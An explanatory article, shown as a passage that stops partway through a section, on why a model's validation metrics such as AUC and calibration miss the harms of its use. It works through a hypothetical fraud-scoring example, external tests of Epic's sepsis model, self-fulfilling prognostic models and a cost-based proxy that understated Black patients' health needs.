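# Model governance and system governance: why a model's validation metrics do not cover the harms that follow from its use

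## What does a model review examine, and what does it leave out?

A *model* here means the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. An *AI system* is that model together with the software, data feeds, thresholds, people and procedures through which the output takes effect. Model governance is the review and control of a model's training data, design, validation results and documentation. System governance is the review and control of how people and software use the model's output, which decisions follow from it, how errors spread, and what the organisation monitors after launch. Model reviewers rely heavily on validation metrics, which measure how well a model's outputs match known answers on a test set. The use of a model with good metrics can still cause a good deal of harm, as simple arithmetic shows.

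A hypothetical benefits agency uses a model to score 100,000 claims for fraud, and 1% of the claims are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and clears 95% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

About 14% of the flags are right (800 of 5,750), even though the model has not malfunctioned. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of honest claims produces far more flags than correctly flagging 80% of fraudulent ones.

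Suppose a flag sends the claim to a caseworker for a second look. At half an hour each, caseworkers spend about 2,500 hours on the false flags, and most of the households never hear of it. If a flag instead stops the payment, 4,950 honest households lose income until somebody corrects the mistake. The model's validation metrics, training data and design are the same in both cases. Only the agency's procedure for handling a flag differs, and a reviewer could not tell from the validation results alone which procedure the agency uses.

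### The steps of a model review

A review usually starts with the data, including its provenance, which is the record of where the data came from and what was done to it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough provenance record, with timestamps, the scripts that cleaned the data, and cryptographic hashes that expose tampering. At the benefits agency, a reviewer would ask which years the past claims cover and who decided that a given claim was fraudulent. If the labels record only the fraud that earlier investigators looked for, the model learns their choices about where to look as well as the signs of fraud.

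The developer next runs the finished model on held-out data, which was kept out of training, and compares the outputs with the known answers. Without this test, a model that had only memorised its training cases would look perfect. The choice of test data also matters. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggest that a model meant for a workplace where the staff are similar to one another should be tested on two datasets, one that matches the staff and another that includes people on whom the model may perform less well, such as children and the elderly.

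The test produces several metrics, which measure different things. Discrimination is the chance that the model scores a random fraudulent claim above a random honest one. Reviewers usually report it as the AUC ("area under the curve"), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the agency kept only the flag and discarded the underlying score, the AUC would be 0.875, counting ties as half. Because the AUC measures only ranking, it does not depend on how common fraud is. It would still be 0.875 if half of all claims were fraudulent, although 94% of the flags would then be right instead of 14%.

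Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the claims it gives a 20% chance of fraud will be fraudulent. A model can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated model leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but makes the probabilities too low.

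Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags (80% here), and specificity is the share of honest claims that it clears (95%). Both depend on a threshold, the score above which a claim gets a flag. A lower threshold catches more fraud and flags more honest people. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for the pair. The agency's model is right on 94.85% of claims, and a rule that cleared every claim unread would be right on 99%. To get from sensitivity and specificity to the share of flags that are right, a reviewer also needs the fraud rate:

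share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × fraud rate) / (sensitivity × fraud rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate))

With the agency's numbers this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or about 0.14.

A careful review then breaks the results down by group, because an average can hide bad results for some groups. Mitchell and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Among the older men it labelled as smiling, the share who were not smiling was much higher than in other groups. Their second example is a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on text containing the words "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while the fifth, after the team had worked on the bias, performed more evenly. Reviewers can catch the harm of uneven performance without studying how a particular website uses the scores.

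### Model cards and system cards

The last step is documentation, usually in a model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended-use section also covers out-of-scope uses, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The metrics section covers the decision threshold and the reasons for choosing it.

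In practice, model cards contain less than the proposal calls for. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, have a card. The median card is about 238 words long, which is short for a document meant to have nine sections. Popular models do better, though not uniformly. In *Learning From the Best* (2026), a keyword check on 18 popular cards found explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but a keyword check does not measure the quality of that material. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ten cards and earlier studies of cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. It found that developers wrote mainly about capability and reliability, and tended to pass over explainability, fairness and the user's autonomy.

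A system card is supposed to go further and describe the whole system in which a model works. Sidhpurwala and colleagues repeat a common comparison of the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. They credit Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk lies at the boundary of the system and not in the model alone. Meta's 22 cards fit that description, explaining products such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram to the people who use them.

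The system cards that leading developers publish in 2026 cover a mixture of model and system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some parts of the system, such as the monitoring OpenAI added to the model's tool use and the protections for users under 18. But OpenAI deliberately ran its main benchmark of unsafe requests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. It built that benchmark from difficult cases and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Both choices make sense for testing a model, but they mean that the scores do not show how often the product fails in ordinary use. To its credit, OpenAI keeps the document current. The change log has six entries from the four weeks after publication, including a correction to results from a misconfigured health test.

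Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which runs to more than 200 pages, describes one model in two systems. Fable and Mythos have identical weights (the numbers learned in training). Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic also tested the model on its own website, where standing safety instructions precede each conversation, and the model handled harmful requests better there. A test of refusals therefore partly measures the system around the model. For prohibited uses and the requirements on high-risk ones, the card refers the reader to a separate Usage Policy. Anthropic seems to have kept much the same list of topics since, judging by the table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on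 the November card.

Google still uses the older name, "model card". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 cards for its Gemini models, dated between February and early November 2026. Their content on use can be very brief. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) covers intended use in one sentence, which lists agentic workflows, coding tasks and "multi-week enterprise processes". For known limitations and acceptable usage, it refers readers to an earlier model's card.

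Documentation is much scarcer for the products that people and other software interact with. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. Nearly all run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish the cards just described. Yet only four of the 30 come with safety evaluations of the agent itself, and 135 of the index's 240 safety-related fields have no public information. Many agent developers seem to treat the evaluation of the underlying model as a substitute for evaluating the agent.

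### What the review leaves out

Even if the benefits agency's model passes every check, with clean data, a sound test, good calibration, similar results across groups and a complete model card, the reviewer may still not know who uses the score. The fraud team asked for it, but a housing department with access to the same database may have started sorting its own applicants by it without telling the model's owner. The reviewer also may not know which decision the score is used for, and the two decisions at the start of the example differ enormously.

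The cost of an error is also missing, and nobody can judge the threshold without it. Suppose that only mistakes have a cost, which is *c* for flagging an honest claim and *m* for missing a fraudulent one. If a claim has probability *p* of fraud, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c* and clearing it has an expected cost of *pm*. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p* is above *c* / (*c* + *m*). If a missed fraud costs €1,900 and a false flag wastes €100 of a caseworker's time, the agency should flag any claim with a probability above 5%. If a false flag instead stops a payment and does €1,900 worth of damage to a household, the agency should flag only claims above 50%. Only 14% of the agency's flags were right, so if the model is well calibrated, some of the flagged claims must have had probabilities below 50%. The threshold that produced the agency's excellent-looking results is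 therefore too low for stopping payments, though it may well suit a second look. The validation data cannot supply *c*, because *c* depends on what the agency does with a flag.

A model review also leaves out the later consequences of an error. A wrongly stopped payment, for example, can leave someone unable to pay rent. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the courts. Speech recognition makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a model-level test can measure that gap. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors can enter the official record, and judges and lawyers may rely on them. The word error rate does not show whether anyone corrects the transcripts before they are used.

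Finally, the procedure also affects whether anyone notices the errors. When caseworkers review every flag, they find the false ones, and within weeks the agency knows that about 14% of its flags are right. When a flag stops the payment without review, the agency hears only from the households that complain. Neither procedure reveals the 200 missed frauds, because the model cleared them along with 94,050 honest claims.

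Researchers' measures also focus more on the model and its output than on how users interact with that output. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 computing papers, and sorted them by the part or parts of the system they assess. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between user and output. Among fairness measures, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. The search covered only published proposals, up to August 2023, so the figures do not describe what companies check in private. Independently of these figures, the paper adopts the view from safety engineering that safety arises from the interaction of technical, human and organisational parts, so harm can occur even when every part works as intended.

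Better reporting of test scores does not by itself make a model review cover the harms that follow from the model's use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme that gathers scattered evaluation results for language models into one format, leaves open whether a score is good enough for a given deployment, because the criteria vary with the use and the jurisdiction. The paper also warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

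One could fairly object that a model review that ignores use is just a bad model review. The original proposal for model cards supports this objection. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers whether a model could inform decisions about health or safety, who might be harmed, and how likely and how large the harm is. Their card for the toxicity classifier lists support for human moderators as an intended use and adds "Not intended for fully automated moderation", which is the same distinction as the one between a second look and a stopped payment. Industry definitions can be broader still. In IBM's explainer *What is model governance?*, Krantz and Jonker include an inventory of every model in use, with its purpose and owner, and continuous monitoring after deployment. They trace the practice to finance, where banks have long had guidance on model risk that covers much of this. Some outside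 assessors have also started to ask about use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has indicators for where in the world people use a model and for its five largest government contracts.

The line between the two kinds of governance depends partly on definitions and partly on what organisations do in practice. A bank that tracks the purpose of every model and monitors the results is already doing some system governance, whatever it calls it. But no developer can establish remotely what happens in another organisation's workplace. Mitchell and colleagues described the model card as one tool among many, to be used alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and better ways for users to report problems. Even if the card for the benefits agency's model included the line "not for stopping payments without a caseworker's decision", someone would still have to check whether the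 payment software followed that restriction.

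## Do validation results hold in the place where a model is used?

Suppose the benefits agency had bought its fraud model from a company that tested it on another country's claims. The AUC of 0.875 would measure how well the model ranks that country's claims, and the agency could not assume the model ranks the agency's claims equally well.

A model's validation results depend on the population it was tested on. If most fraudsters in the test data had claimed for dead relatives, almost any model would rank them above honest claimants, so the AUC depends partly on how hard the cases are to tell apart. The results also depend on how fraud is defined, because a conviction, a repayment order and an investigator's suspicion would each produce a different list of "fraudulent" claims from the same files. If scores are calculated after an investigator has opened a file, the model can use the fact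 that the file is open, which makes it look better than it is. Changing the threshold does not affect the AUC, but it changes the share of flags that are correct.

All four have affected the published results for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use.

### The test at Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, built its original sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet.

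The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* summarises an independent test of the tool that Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. It counted a patient as having sepsis if the records met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or contained a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. The tool's AUC was 0.63. The results for an alert at a score of 6 or more were as follows:

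| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552) while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. About 12% of the alerts were correct (843 of 6,971), so clinicians would have had to assess roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis.

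Even the 843 correct alerts overstate the model's usefulness, because clinicians had often recognised the sepsis themselves. Of these patients, 660 had received antibiotics by three hours after onset and 183 had not. The 183 are 7% of all sepsis cases. They are a larger share of the cases that clinicians missed, although Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, presents the 7% as that share. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, 60% of the 1,709 patients without an alert received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of about 870 late-treated patients, or roughly a fifth, and produced alerts for 38 patients for each one it flagged.

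The AUC could not have revealed this, because its calculation uses only the scores and the sepsis labels. If clinicians had treated all 843 flagged patients late, the AUC would have been the same, but the model would have been far more useful. To find the 183, the researchers had to look up when each patient received antibiotics.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reports. It said that the model is meant to identify patients who are harder to recognise, and that in real-time use it would probably have found 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, whereas attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one.

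The reply about purpose is reasonable, because a model that finds 183 late-treated patients could be worth having if the hospital can handle the other 6,788 alerts. The reply about the threshold is weaker. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed at least as many sepsis cases, and probably more. The threshold also can't explain an AUC of 0.63, since the AUC does not depend on it.

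### What counts as sepsis, and when

Singh attributed the gap to the two sides measuring different things. Epic had counted cases hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

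Later work supports this account. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that another team, which identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, obtained an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, at the top of Epic's range.

Timing has an even larger effect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) evaluated the original model at Michigan again, using 77,582 hospitalisations, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They kept the patients, the definition of sepsis and the alert threshold of 6 the same, and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

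| Scores counted | AUC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient formally met the criteria for sepsis. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, a problem called label leakage. An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, so leakage may not explain the whole fall in performance. But an alert is most useful before anyone has acted, and for that period the model ranked patients no better than chance.

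Dutta and colleagues similarly varied the definition of sepsis, using a revised version of the model. They ran it without alerting clinicians during 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The results depended on the definition, and a hospital could truthfully report any of them. Sepsis-3, the definition common in clinical research, produced 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The CDC's surveillance definition produced 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. The definition behind Medicare's quality reporting produced 2,366 cases and the highest AUC, 0.94. Yet at the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, 11.4% of flags were correct under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under the Medicare definition, largely because the Medicare definition counts fewer than half as many cases.

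### Other hospitals and the revised model

Similar problems appeared outside Michigan. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 comparison in which the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at Northwell Health, pooled independent tests of Epic's prediction tools and found that results in real hospitals were lower than Epic's own and varied widely. TechTarget reports that the review covered 22 studies at 34 sites and that the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65.

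Epic released the revised model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a regression formula, and a hospital can train it further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had trained the model on local data. To make the sites comparable, the researchers used the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

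| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis rate among patients tested | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The revised model had a higher AUC than the original at every site. The original, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own AUC range for the revised model, 0.83 to 0.86, was reasonably accurate this time.

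A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. MetroHealth would have flagged many more patients at Michigan's threshold of 14. Rarity also matters, as it did at the benefits agency. MetroHealth has the best AUC of the four, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

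The bottom row of the table matters most at Michigan. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count has not come back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. The model had no reliable score for these patients before they became septic. At Michigan, a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. Wong and colleagues point out that the alerts were already live during the test. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 uses to identify a case, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new model, which is somewhat reassuring.

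Much of the variation between sites probably comes from differences in their patients. The Michigan and Oregon data came from large referral centres, where patients are sicker and sepsis often develops later in the stay. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar pattern within one hospital group. The AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours of each score was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A model can have a high AUC in an emergency department because it ranks people with minor complaints below people who are gravely ill, but in intensive care nearly everyone is gravely ill. Over two thirds of the encounters in that study were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC per encounter was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients.

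Local training also limits what one hospital can learn from another's results, because each hospital then has its own version of the model. A test at Emory is, strictly speaking, a test of a different model from the one in Oregon.

### The burden of alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse may see several alerts for the same person. In the 2021 study, clinicians who responded every time the score passed the threshold would have needed 109 assessments to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation. For the revised model, Wong and colleagues reported a four-hour figure of 24 to 69, depending on the site. The figure was 21 to 35 over the next 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the whole stay. Four to eight assessments per case may be tolerable if an alert only adds a patient to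 a watchlist, but interrupting a doctor 30 times for one case is much harder to justify.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated a sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Counting each hospitalisation once, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then tested, at each hour of a stay, whether the highest score from the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

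Counting per hospitalisation makes the model look better in two ways. For a patient with sepsis, the count uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out any false alarms earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but most of those stays were short and left little time for a false alarm. Their median length was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for sepsis patients.

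Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come at the right time. The hospital chooses the mute, and a test of the model's raw scores would not include its effect.

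The hourly result at Tufts is unusually low. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they assessed individual scores over a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours. Both studies tested locally trained versions, whereas Tufts ran Epic's general version. The averaging methods also differed, and it is not clear how much of the gap is due to each difference.

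### What local testing can find

A hospital could learn nearly everything described so far from its own records. It would run the model silently for a few months, choose the definition of sepsis that its clinicians care about, discard the scores produced after treatment began, and count the alerts at the threshold and mute setting it planned to use. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested the model silently. Hospitals would also need to repeat this test from time to time, since results can drift as patients and practices change.

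More hospitals now say they test their models locally. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In the 2024 survey, 71% reported testing all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% for bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026) reports that in the 2023 data, rural hospitals and those in deprived areas tested less often than well-resourced ones.

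These figures probably overstate how many hospitals validate locally. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 replied. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the 2024 question also covered tests on data from the hospital "or health system". A small community hospital could answer yes because of a test at its group's main teaching hospital, where the patients may be quite different. We also cannot tell from a yes whether the test excluded scores from after treatment. At Michigan, excluding them lowered the result from 0.87 to 0.47.

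Adoption has not closely followed the evidence either. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model and more than 100 organisations still used the original, by Epic's count.

The low AUC at Michigan was a failure of the model in that setting, and a better local review of the model was enough to find it. The reviewers needed scores, outcomes and reliable times, and could do the review without watching anyone respond to an alert. The late-treated patients and the muted alerts are borderline cases, because reviewers have to know what clinicians had already done or how the hospital had set up its software, but they can still get the answer from existing records and a simulation.

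Hospitals cannot tell from records of scores and outcomes whether the alerts help patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. But it compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so staff who had become more alert to sepsis may simply have recorded more mild cases. Even if the model had an excellent AUC at a hospital, the hospital would still have to find out whether nurses respond to the alerts, what treatment follows, and which other patients wait in the meantime. An accurate model can still lead to harm at any of those points, and repeating the validation on better data would not reveal it.

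## Can a model that stays accurate in use still cause harm?

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how much it would change the patient's prospects. Most clinical prediction models instead estimate how the patient will fare if doctors keep treating people as they did in the past. Sometimes a forecast is enough to decide what to do. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give the example of an umbrella. Everyone knows what an umbrella does, so people can decide whether to carry one from a good rain forecast alone. The effect of a cancer treatment is less certain and varies from patient to patient, and an accurate survival forecast does not show how much the treatment would help.

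Raji and colleagues express the difference as two rules. Write Y(0) for a person's outcome without the intervention, Y(1) for the outcome with it, and X for what the decision-maker knows about the person. An organisation that targets risk intervenes when the expected value of Y(0), given X, passes a threshold. One that targets benefit intervenes when the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0), given X, passes a threshold. Both rules select the same people if those at highest risk also benefit most. Ordinary validation cannot check whether they do, because it compares each prediction with the one outcome the person actually had.

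A model can accurately predict who is at risk without identifying who would benefit most from help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York, which sent reminders to randomly chosen students who had not yet renewed their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. If the university could remind only half of the students, choosing those whom a model predicted were least likely to apply would do very poorly, because the reminders worked better on students with a middling chance of applying, who needed only a push. The best policy put those students first and achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, whereas choosing half at random would achieve 50%.

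An organisation may still have good reasons to target the people at highest risk. Many US homelessness services rank people by their predicted chance of becoming homeless again, which gives priority to the worst-off even if others would gain more from the same help. Raji and colleagues ask only that organisations make this choice openly rather than inherit it from whichever tool they adopted. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows a similar problem with choosing between tools. An outreach provider who picks a model by its AUC or squared error alone may not get the best results from the programme.

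### A harmful policy with a rising AUC

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live for another six months. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helps most.

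To see what happens to the metrics, suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. With fast-growing tumours, 40% of patients survive if they get radiotherapy and 20% if they don't. With slow-growing tumours, 70% survive either way.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital treats only slow tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
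| All survivors | 110 | 90 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC is calculated by pairing every survivor with every patient who died, which gives 9,900 pairs under either policy, and finding the share in which the model ranks the survivor higher, with ties counted as half. When the hospital treats everyone, the model ranks the survivor higher in 4,200 pairs and ties in 4,500, which gives 6,450 of 9,900, or 0.65. Under the new policy, it ranks the survivor higher in 5,600 pairs and ties in 3,700, which gives 7,450 of 9,900, or 0.75. The AUC rises because the policy widens the gap in survival between the two groups, which makes the patients easier to rank.

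None of the extra deaths would look like a mistake, because the model gave a poor prognosis to all 80 of the fast-tumour patients who died. If radiotherapy kills nobody, 60 of them would have died even with it, and no doctor could tell them apart from the 20 it would have saved. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) calls a prophecy "transformative" if the prediction changes the outcome, as it did for the 20. She argues that a prophecy can also be a problem when it changes only how the outcome comes about, as it did for the 60, who died without radiotherapy.

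Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its treatment threshold self-fulfilling if the AUC after deployment is at least as high as before, and harmful for a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. Their main theorem is that a non-trivial subset of models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. It assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

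Under these assumptions, if the hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good prognosis and the treatment hurts neither group, the AUC cannot fall. If the hospital also used to treat everyone, and the treatment helps the group that loses it, the policy is harmful. Neither condition depends on the model's AUC on past data, so a better model or a successful validation at another hospital would not prevent the harm.

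A change in AUC can still be informative to someone who knows the old policy and the new one. The paper works out what it means in each case:

| Hospital now treats | It used to treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
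| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, which covers many early-warning tools, a falling AUC is a good sign. Suppose the hospital had treated no one and then used the model to find and treat the fast tumours. Survival in that group would rise from 20% to 40%, and the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.65. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon a policy that was saving 20 lives.

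Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this kind of effect could help explain results like the low AUC of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. It is probably not the main explanation there, because the AUC for the same patients under the same care varied widely depending on which scores the researchers counted.

The theorem shows that a harmful model can have a good AUC, but not how often this happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations in which harmful, self-fulfilling policies appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. But the simulations used the simple set-up, whereas real models use many features, and doctors seldom treated everyone or no one before a model was introduced. The paper leaves those cases to later work.

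### What calibration reveals

Calibration is more sensitive to the harm than AUC is. The hospital's model was trained on records of treated patients, so it predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Once the hospital stops treating these patients, 20% survive, and the model is no longer calibrated for that group.

A second theorem in the paper generalises this. A model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group it distinguishes, either the treatment policy has not changed or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed the average outcome in any group, and has been useless for treatment decisions. Perfectly stable calibration would rule out both the harm in the radiotherapy example and any benefit. In practice nobody can confirm that calibration is perfect.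 *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) points out that numerical features often give each patient a unique predicted probability, which leaves no group of similar predictions to check.

A loss of calibration is also hard to interpret. If the hospital had started treating fast tumours instead of stopping, the model would have predicted 20% survival and 40% would have survived. The error is 20 percentage points in both cases but in opposite directions. A reviewer who saw patients doing worse than predicted could suspect the policy, but a sicker group of patients would produce the same pattern.

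The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, but here retraining would remove the poor calibration that warns of the harm. A model retrained on the new data predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.75, but 20 more patients in every 200 die than when the hospital treated everyone.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong target

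The hospital predicted the outcome it cared about, but developers often predict a convenient substitute. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply models of this type to about 200 million people a year.

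The researchers obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

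The score was fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% they cost $35,541 and $34,059. A reviewer who checked calibration by race against cost, the model's own target, would have passed it. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

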